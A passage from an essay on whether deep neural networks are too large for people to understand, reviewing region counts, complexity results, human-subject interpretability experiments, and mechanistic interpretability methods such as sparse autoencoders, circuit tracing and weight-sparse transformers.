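where T is a constant and n is the number of input variables. The number of layers doesn't appear, but n is an exponent. A digit image has 784 pixels, and when a network has fewer units than input variables, the bound becomes 2 to the power of the number of units. For 60 units that is about a billion billion, which is every possible combination of units being on or off. So a network that looks fairly simple along any line may still have far too many regions to list. The number of input variables has a lot to do with this, as it does in the theorem from *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, describe listing all the regions of a network as prohibitive, and estimate their number by sampling instead.

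These counts weaken one of Søgaard's arguments against Zerilli. Programmers can translate a network into a decision tree, but a tree with a separate leaf for each region can be astronomically larger than the network. So the translation doesn't show that a network is as easy to read as a tree with the same number of parameters.

The regions are more helpful for explaining single decisions. An auditor can extract the exact formula that the network applied to one loan applicant. With 20 input variables, the formula has 20 coefficients and a constant, but it holds only inside the applicant's region. Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units, so each formula covers a smaller range of cases in a larger network. Size therefore makes explanation harder here, although the formulas in neighbouring regions may be so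 similar that crossing the boundary hardly matters. The experiments used small networks with piecewise linear units. Large language models contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so the region counts do not apply to them directly.

### Questions that may have no quick answer

The best mathematical support for the size claim comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively, and most researchers in the field doubt that one exists.

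A network that poses such a problem is easy to build. For example, a network could check a hospital's Sunday rota using 50 inputs, one for each nurse, set to 1 if the nurse works and 0 if not. One rule is that if Carla works, Anna or Ben must work too. A single hidden unit can check this by computing max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 if Carla works without either of them and 0 otherwise. Two hundred such units check 200 rules, each about three nurses. The network's output is max(0, 1 − number of broken rules), which is 1 if the rota is valid and 0 otherwise.

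This network is easy to understand, and whenever it rejects a rota, anyone can point to the broken rule. It is harder to tell whether the network would accept any rota at all. There are over a million billion possible rotas, and problems of this form are among the best-known NP-hard ones. A person can therefore understand completely how a model works and still have no known quick, general way to answer some questions about it.

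In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer such questions for different kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. One question was how few inputs must change to reverse a decision. Fast methods exist for linear models and decision trees, but the problem is NP-hard for neural networks. Another was to find the smallest set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. A fast method exists for linear models, but the problem is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for networks. These results fit Zerilli's view better than Søgaard's, because both questions stay manageable for a linear model as it grows. The difference between a linear model and a network is therefore not just a matter of size.

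In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham took the same approach to circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. One version of the task is to find the smallest set of units that gives the same output without the rest. They found that many versions were intractable, and that many remained so when they limited features of the network or the circuit, or accepted approximate answers. They did find fast methods for some more modest searches, such as for a circuit that accounts for the behaviour but may not be the smallest.

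All of these are worst-case results. On the usual assumptions, they rule out a fast method that works for every network, but a few difficult networks are enough to make a problem hard in this sense. A modern solver would normally solve the rota problem for 50 nurses in a fraction of a second, and solvers often handle industrial problems thousands of times larger. The theorems do not establish whether trained networks are mostly easy cases or mostly hard ones.

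The theorems also concern the best possible answer, and people often don't need the best one. A rejected applicant would be glad to know three changes that would reverse the decision, even if two would have been enough. Anyone can check those three changes by running the model once more, though proving that no shorter list exists may take impossibly long. A claim that certain facts guarantee a decision is harder to check than a list of changes, because it covers every combination of the remaining inputs.

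The theorems justify scepticism about general promises. A vendor who offers a tool that quickly finds the smallest correct explanation for any network is almost certainly overstating what it does, and a regulator who required such a tool would be requiring something impossible. A regulator could still require an auditor to answer particular questions about a particular network, and find out by trying whether that network is one of the hard cases.

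## Experiments on how much of a model people can process

The theorems about hard questions limit computers as much as people, but the claim that deep networks are too large to understand is about people. Psychologists have been measuring how much people can keep in mind since long before deep networks existed. In the late 2010s, computer scientists began running larger experiments in which people worked with small models and tried to predict the output of each, sometimes with fewer than ten parameters to consider.

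### Seven items, or about four

The best-known figure for human capacity comes from the psychologist George Miller. His paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it back. In one of them, by Hayes, people could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable English words. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit. If memory held a fixed amount of information, people who could repeat only nine binary digits could not have repeated even one word. Miller concluded that short-term memory holds a roughly fixed number of items, which he called chunks, however much information each one contains.

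People can therefore remember more by making bigger chunks. Miller described an experiment in which Sidney Smith found that 20 people could repeat nine binary digits, or seven digits from 0 to 7. Smith then taught them to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 000 100 becomes 5 0 4. After five or ten minutes of study, everyone could repeat more binary digits, though fewer than Smith had expected, apparently because people lost part of the next group while still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits without an error.

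Miller suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the later evidence and put the limit lower, at three to five chunks, when people can't regroup the material. Cowan defined a chunk as a set of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with anything else the person has in mind. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are four chunks for an American who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS, and up to twelve for someone who doesn't. The figure of four is not settled. Cowan listed seven opposing views, including that short-term memory is limited by time rather than by the number of items, and that no separate short-term memory exists.

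This makes it hard to infer a limit on understanding from the number of parameters. The number of chunks in a model depends on what the reader already knows. For someone who recognises that the nine-parameter network computes the absolute difference, the network is one chunk, and so is the version with 8,001 parameters.

Cowan also excluded experiments in which the material stays in view, because people can then look again to refresh their memory. A doctor with a scoring sheet on the desk can do the same, so she can work through a hundred rules one at a time while holding only a few in mind. The limit of about four chunks therefore matters when a person has to consider several things together, but it doesn't set a maximum size for a model that people can follow.

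### Variables that people have to consider together

Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other, so people can't understand them separately. For example, a late payment might raise a borrower's risk more when income is low. If income makes this difference only for renters, the interaction is three-way.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of interactions between variables. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The participants were academics used to reading this type of data, according to a summary quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. In its news release on the experiment, the University of Queensland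 (2005) reported that confidence also fell, and warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and make the wrong decision.

This evidence supports the size claim better than memory span does, but it concerns interactions between variables, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a model's variables interact. The linear credit model with 10,000 input variables has no interactions, while five yes-or-no variables that all interact need a table of only 32 entries. Anyone could look up an entry in that table, but if Halford and colleagues are right, hardly anyone could grasp the whole pattern. Combining variables into a familiar concept can make this easier. For example, a doctor who thinks in terms of body mass index has already merged height and weight into one variable.

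### When seeing the model makes people worse

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested what happens when people see more or less of a model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some used a model with two input variables, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Half of each group saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other half saw only the predicted price. The two models predicted the same price, after rounding, for nearly all the apartments, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was displayed.

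The first experiment split 1,250 participants about evenly among these four groups and a fifth that had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between the guess and the prediction measured how well they could simulate the model. People who could see the two-variable model guessed its predictions significantly more accurately than the other three groups with a model did.

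People who could see all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than those who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. An eight-variable linear model has nine parameters, including its constant, the same number as the small network that computes the absolute difference.

The researchers also tested whether people notice a model's mistakes. Their models didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so the researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. Participants in every group overestimated the price, but those who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's bad prediction. The published test statistics imply that the gap between participants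 who saw the coefficients and those who didn't was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. For a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction.

One possible reason is information overload, since people who are busy with coefficients may not look properly at the apartment. Another is anchoring, in which a number someone has just written down pulls their next estimate towards it. People who could simulate the model well had just written down its inflated price.

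Two further experiments help distinguish between these explanations. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the visible model disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, didn't ask participants to guess the model's prediction. The disadvantage returned, at slightly over a third of a standard deviation, but disappeared again for participants who saw a red message telling them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants in the fourth experiment had no guess of their own to anchor on, so information overload is the likelier cause of the disadvantage.

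Seeing the model didn't help people on ordinary apartments either. They followed the visible two-variable model no more closely than the hidden eight-variable one, although they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. These results give reason to doubt that doctors will catch errors merely because they can see the formula. A hospital could address this inexpensively by asking doctors for their own judgment before showing them the model's prediction, or by having the software flag unusual patients.

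The participants were lay people earning between $1 and $2.50 for a task in which mistakes hurt nobody, and the model was always linear. A surgeon who has used one risk score for ten years may behave differently. The researchers, who were acting as auditors, did benefit from seeing the model's nine coefficients. They could tell at once that the model overpriced extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartments that would expose the error.

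### Longer rules and unfamiliar concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked which kinds of complexity slow people down most. They used decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables to someone who is grumpy on a rainy day. To keep people from relying on what they already knew, they wrote rules about the food preferences of aliens and, in a parallel version, about medicines for sick aliens.

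Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked someone else's recommendation, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and analysed responses from 52 to 70 of them per experiment. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. The researchers measured accuracy, participants' ratings of difficulty, and the time taken to reach a correct answer.

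| Addition to the rules | Extra time, food version | Extra time, medical version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more rule | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. The researchers sometimes wrote out the combination in full each time, and sometimes defined a name for it once and used the name afterwards. They expected the names to help, but the names slowed people down by 8 seconds in the food version of the experiment and 13 seconds in the medical version. This was the only effect that was statistically significant in both versions, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither.

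This fits what Smith found, though it seems to contradict Miller. A new name works as a chunk only after the reader has practised it. Until then, it is one more thing to look up. The same probably applies to learned features inside a network. If an auditor tells a radiologist that a unit responds to the edge of a tumour, the radiologist has known that concept for years. A feature with a made-up name and a half-page definition is likely to be a burden at first.

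None of these additions significantly reduced accuracy, probably because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. Participants got significantly more questions wrong when asked what would happen if a fact changed than when asked to work out the recommendation. A rejected borrower is likely to ask that kind of what-if question. The largest decision set had only ten rules, so the experiments provide little evidence about the size at which performance would fall sharply.

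Shorter models are not always easier to understand, and the amount of detail that helps depends on the task. In a second paper on the experiments, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage and colleagues list several earlier studies in which people found larger models more interpretable. In one, by Kulesza and colleagues, people needed a fairly complete explanation of a recommendation system to form an accurate idea of how it worked. Lage and colleagues also cite work on clinical software in which very detailed explanations led people to rely on the software too much.

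### Working through a neural network by hand

Unlike the experiments above, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave people a neural network to follow, along with a decision tree and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They recruited 1,000 people with at least a high-school education on the website Prolific, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

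Participants saw the decision tree as an ordinary flow chart. For the other two models, they worked through each multiplication and addition on a worksheet. One worksheet reproduced in the paper is for a network with two input variables and 25 parameters. After working out whether the model's answer was yes or no, participants had to say what it would be if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier figures but had no blanks for redoing the calculation. The correct answer was yes half of the time, so someone guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

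| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the second question, people's results for the network could be explained by chance. The first column also overstates how many people could do the calculation, because those who got lost would still be right about half the time. If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, only about one person in five worked out the network's answer, and only slightly more than one in four worked out the logistic regression's. The difference between these two models on the first question was not statistically significant. Some participants spent more than half an hour on the network.

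Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to produce each output. People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell for decision trees but showed no clear trend within the other two kinds of model, perhaps because these covered a narrower range of sizes or because some participants never understood the task. Nobody could reliably handle the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations. They note that they can't tell whether the number of operations or something about networks caused the difficulty, because they didn't test other kinds of model with that many operations.

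The failures don't prove that the networks had no simple description. Slack and colleagues chose data so simple that all three kinds of model could reach 100% accuracy on the test cases, so one weighted sum was enough to separate the yes cases from the no cases. On those cases, a formula with three parameters could do everything that a network with 25 did. Participants had the network's arithmetic but not the formula, which could have made the second question much easier to answer.

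### Where the limit falls

A logistic regression with five input variables has six parameters and takes about fifteen steps by hand. The logistic regressions in this experiment were no larger, yet people got more than a third of the answers wrong. A linear credit model with 50 input variables needs 50 multiplications and 50 additions for each applicant, which reaches the level at which Slack and colleagues suspect people struggle. Few people would call such a model a black box. The first step of the argument from size is therefore true, even for models far smaller than its supporters have in mind.

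People's inability to process all the numbers in a model doesn't by itself justify special treatment for deep networks, because it also applies to linear models with many variables. If a bank said that its 50-variable formula couldn't be explained because customers can't do the sum in their heads, a regulator would rightly tell it to find another way to explain the formula. Treating deep networks differently would require a further reason. The large number of interactions in a network could be one, and the experiment with academics gives us a reason to take it seriously.

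Some models fall below the limit, including a short list of rules and a scoring sheet that awards a few whole-number points for each risk factor, since people can memorise it. The number of operations also doesn't reflect some important differences between models, such as their total size. Slack and colleagues count 17 operations for a case that passes five branching points in a decision tree and 32 for one that passes ten. At that rate, the balanced tree with a million endings would take only 62 operations for each patient, although nobody could survey the whole tree.

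### Experiments with real deep networks

People have also predicted the decisions of deep networks without reading any parameters. Part-prototype classifiers are image-recognition networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of their training pictures, called prototypes, and display the matches. In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, participants looked at 607 sets of these matches and tried to predict what the network had decided. Their accuracy depended heavily on what the network displayed. They were right for between 85% and 96% of the pictures with four of the methods, but for only 49% with a fifth, ProtoPool. The researchers attribute the low score to ProtoPool's design, which lets one prototype belong to several classes. The matches came from the same decision that people were predicting, so some may have revealed the answer, and a correct prediction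 doesn't prove that the matches describe the network's calculation faithfully.

Larger networks could also be easier to understand piece by piece, if each unit had a narrower function. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on image-recognition networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people some pictures that activated a given unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. People could choose correctly if they had worked out what the unit responded to. Making the networks larger did not by itself make their units easier to interpret.

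People without special training can do the task, since it requires only looking at pictures, but it tests one unit at a time. Someone could pass it for every unit and still not know how the units combine to produce a diagnosis. It also assumes that single units are the right pieces to study, which is doubtful if several learned features share the same units.

The participants in the remaining experiment were four top chess grandmasters. The experiment used AlphaZero, a chess program built around a neural network, which learned by playing against itself rather than by studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that go beyond what chess players already know. They chose positions that illustrate these concepts and gave them to the grandmasters. All four got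 better at solving such positions.

Schut and colleagues' study shows that experts can learn something new from inside a network, which counts against the view that its contents must be too alien for humans to grasp. The study had only four participants, too few to show how often such teaching works. It also taught only particular concepts, so nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's knowledge a person could learn this way. A grandmaster who has learned a new idea about piece sacrifices still can't predict AlphaZero's next move in every game. Similarly, a hospital would need more than a few good ideas from a network before relying on it.

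Chess players are also unusually well prepared to learn from a network. In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon found that strong players remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their explanation was that strong players see familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, where beginners see single pieces. A concept from AlphaZero adds one more pattern to the thousands that a grandmaster already knows. Radiologists have a similar knowledge of patterns in scans, so they might learn from a network in the same way, but most loan applicants have no such knowledge of credit data.

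## Laboratory studies of what happens inside deep networks

Schut and colleagues had to find a concept inside AlphaZero before they could teach it to grandmasters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such concepts and try to describe in plain language what a trained network computes. Their main reply to the claim that networks are too large to understand is that nobody needs to go through the parameters one at a time. If a network's activity breaks into parts that a person can describe separately, that person can understand one part without holding the others in mind. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this property decomposability in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and they think that reverse engineering a network depends on it.

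In image-recognition networks, some single units respond to one describable thing, such as a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Such units seem to be rare in large language models, where many units respond to several unrelated things.

### Why single units mix meanings

Elhage and colleagues explain the mixing geometrically. The activations of a layer with n units are a list of n numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in n-dimensional space. On their account, each learned feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and the arrow is the sum of the features present. At most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, so a layer can hold only n features without overlap. But the number of directions that are almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. In 10,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random usually lie within about a degree of a right angle. A network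 can therefore store many more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition.

The drawback is that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it seem slightly active too. This matters little if each feature is usually absent, because two features are then rarely active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

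Suppose an X-ray network has to record three findings in two activations, which can be negative:

| Finding | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken rib | 1 | 0 |
| Pacemaker | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Printed label | −0.6 | −0.8 |

A pacemaker of strength 2 gives an activation of −1.2 in unit 1 and 1.6 in unit 2. Unit 1 changes with all three findings and unit 2 with two of them, so neither unit has a simple meaning, but three short descriptions fully account for both units' activations.

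If this is right, a network can be hard to understand because it has too few units for the features it stores. Elhage and colleagues suggest that networks in effect imitate, with some noise, a much larger network in which every feature has its own unit. That larger network would have more parameters but be easier to understand, contrary to the size claim. The researchers also trained networks that computed absolute values in superposition, so a large network could contain something like the nine-parameter network without any units dedicated to it.

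These were toy networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their findings would carry over to real ones. Simply making a network larger doesn't seem to give features their own units, since Zimmermann and colleagues found no such benefit in image networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that toy networks with 1,000 features represented frequent features better than rare ones, and mostly represented a feature either fully or hardly at all. If medical networks behave the same way, a disease that appears in only a handful of training scans may have no direction for an auditor to find.

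### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

An auditor sees the two activations, not the table of findings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the table from a large sample of activations. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns the list of activations x into strengths for a much longer list of candidate features:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, bᵢ is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

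x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a list of constants. Training adjusts all these weights and constants to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalizes every active feature in proportion to its strength and the length of its direction, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, little in the training would push the autoencoder to describe each case with only a few features.

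In the X-ray example, suppose the autoencoder has found the right three directions, also uses them as its encoder weights, and has constants of zero. For the activations (−1.2, 1.6), the strength of the pacemaker feature is (−0.6 × −1.2) + (0.8 × 1.6) = 2. The totals for the broken rib and the label are −1.2 and −0.56, which the encoder sets to 0. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), an exact reconstruction. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.2.

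A different autoencoder might have four features that mean only "unit 1 up", "unit 1 down", "unit 2 up" and "unit 2 down". It also rebuilds the activations exactly, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, but its penalty is 0.28, so training would lead to the autoencoder with the pacemaker feature instead. If the scan shows a broken rib and a pacemaker, both of strength 2, the activations are (0.8, 1.6). Describing them correctly carries a penalty of at least 0.4, but using the four meaningless features reduces it to 0.24. If the two findings often occurred together, training could therefore produce the wrong features even though the reconstruction was perfect. The method relies on features being rare, just as superposition does.

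### Millions of learned features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial language model from Anthropic. This mattered because earlier work had used much smaller models. The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model.

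Some of the features correspond to easily named concepts. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in text in several languages, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responds to errors in computer code, including division by zero and a misspelt variable name, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by fixing a feature at an artificially high or low value and observing the output. When they raised the code-error feature while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they lowered it for faulty code, the model predicted the output that the corrected code would have given. They also raised a feature for addition while asking what a multiplication function returned for 1 and 2, and the model answered 3 instead of 2. These interventions are much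 better evidence than a list of matching texts, because a feature can be active when a concept appears without affecting what the model does.

The features are also easier to interpret than the units. Templeton and colleagues took a sample of features and looked for the unit whose activity best matched each one. The correlation was 0.3 or less for 82% of the features, so an auditor who looked at the units one by one would have missed something the autoencoder found.

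This may just replace one unmanageable list with another. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, which leaves about 12 million working features. Reading their labels at one per second would take four and a half months, and they describe only one layer. But fewer than 300 features were active on average for a single token, and a reader could get through those labels in five minutes. As in the decision tree with a million endings, a single case is manageable although the whole is not, but here 300 features can all affect the result at once.

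Nobody knows how many features a complete list would contain. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest autoencoder. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with around a billion working features. They thought their list might be orders of magnitude too short, and that completing it with the same methods would take more computing power than training the model had taken.

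The number of features for a concept also depends on the autoencoder's size. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. An auditor may find broad features more convenient than narrow ones, but choosing a size for convenience makes it harder to argue that the autoencoder simply reveals the parts the model uses.

### Labels written by language models

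Nobody can label 12 million features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 units in the main processing layers of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 read passages that activated a unit and wrote a short description. A second copy then used only the description to predict the unit's activations on other text. Each description's score was roughly the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. Just over 1,000 units, about one in 300, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, and the large majority scored poorly.

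Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus to run a similar test on 100 random autoencoder features and 100 random units of Claude 3 Sonnet. Descriptions of the features predicted activations significantly better than descriptions of the units did. They also had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well passages matched a feature's description. For four features chosen because they were straightforward, passages that activated a feature strongly matched its description well, while those that activated it weakly often matched less well.

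Anyone can check a label against new text without knowing how the labeller produced it, so it matters less than it seems to that the labeller is itself an opaque model. A bigger problem is that the ratings measure only whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. If a feature labelled "applicant is pregnant" stayed at zero, an auditor couldn't conclude that a lender's model ignored pregnancy, because the label may be too broad or the model may also represent pregnancy through other features.

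### What the autoencoders miss

The reconstructions in *Scaling Monosemanticity* accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, so up to 35% was missing. The missing part could be mostly noise or could include the reason for an unusual decision. As the X-ray example shows, even a perfect reconstruction can use the wrong parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data, for which the researchers knew the true features. Three of four leading types recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation. Artificial data may be unlike the inside of a language model, but these results mean that a good reconstruction score is very weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts.

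Practical tests have also been disappointing. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of sparse autoencoder features and linear probes for detecting harmful intent in requests to a language model, including requests unlike the training examples. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to examples that researchers have labelled harmful or harmless. The probes worked better and needed less computation, which is partly why the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

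*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion on difficult detection tasks. Autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers describe how promising early results disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare against. They had wanted the autoencoders to work better, which makes the negative result more credible.

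The success of the probes also weakens the claim that deep networks are too large to understand. A probe has one weight for each activation, so it is tiny compared with the model, yet it can extract a useful fact from the model's activity. However, someone must first think of the question and collect labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues value autoencoders because these can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. An auditor who already suspects that a network reads the printed label on a scan should probably use a probe. The detection experiments are less relevant to an auditor who doesn't know what to suspect, because the researchers chose the concepts in advance.

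### Tracing the steps to an answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing how active features lead to an output, which a list of those features doesn't explain. The researchers trained a substitute for a language model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process each token separately. Like an autoencoder, the substitute has a very large number of features, few of which are active at once. It differs in having to reproduce what the perceptrons compute, which lets the researchers see how earlier features influence later ones.

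For a particular prompt, researchers draw a graph of how the network's features influence one another. If a feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to that feature. The sum of all such contributions determines whether the later feature becomes active.

In one example, an 18-layer model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph's three main paths, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated features that promote words with D, A and G, respectively, in the right position. These features then activated others that promote "DAG" as a whole. Separate features indicated that the text was inside an acronym that already began with N. The word "National" had almost no effect in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mattered by influencing attention, which moves information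 from one token to another and which their method held fixed.

The same group found comparable steps in a medical question, where the stakes are higher than with an acronym. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked what to check next. The prompt did not name a diagnosis, but features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, became active and led the model to suggest asking about another symptom of the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the suggestion changed. A doctor would recognise this as sensible reasoning, but it is one chosen case and is weak evidence of how often the model reasons this way about patients.

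The method leaves out much of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the substitute in place and found that, excluding the easiest cases, its most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time. For each graph, they therefore added a correction that makes the outputs match exactly on that prompt. The correction is itself unexplained, and the substitute could still reach the same answer by a different route. To check for this, the researchers altered features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. They generally agreed, with some exceptions.

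The graphs are also large. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections before pruning. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. People made the simple diagram for "DAG" by grouping similar features and naming the groups. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

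A success rate of one in four is useful for research, where a scientist can choose the cases that work, but inadequate for a bank that must give every rejected applicant an explanation. A graph of one answer also doesn't describe the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read connections that hold across all prompts, but found them harder to interpret because many were interference. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue more generally that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how the whole works, which is what people need to know about safety. They think researchers can explain the whole system by coordinating their work as life scientists do.

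*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain why attention moves information between particular tokens, an explanation that was missing from the "DAG" example.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled instead of untangling it afterward. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many units.

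The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for a small circuit that could do it alone, with the rest of the network fixed at its average activation. The search can't guarantee finding the smallest circuit, a problem that Adolfi and colleagues found intractable in many versions. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

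The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early unit is active for any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quotation, a later part of the network uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. A reader can follow this in a few minutes, even though the full network has far too many parameters to read.

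A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this would fail on long lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, for example, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The model did fail when they tested it on long lists, and ordinary networks of similar ability that nobody had analyzed failed in the same way.

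This is a small but clear example of what outcome testing can miss. The model would have scored very well on a test set of short lists, and the researchers knew which further test to run because they understood the mechanism.

The experiment also shows that a network with more parameters, counting those set to zero, can be easier to understand. When Gao and colleagues made the network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. When they kept the network's size fixed and removed more weights, it became easier to interpret but less capable.

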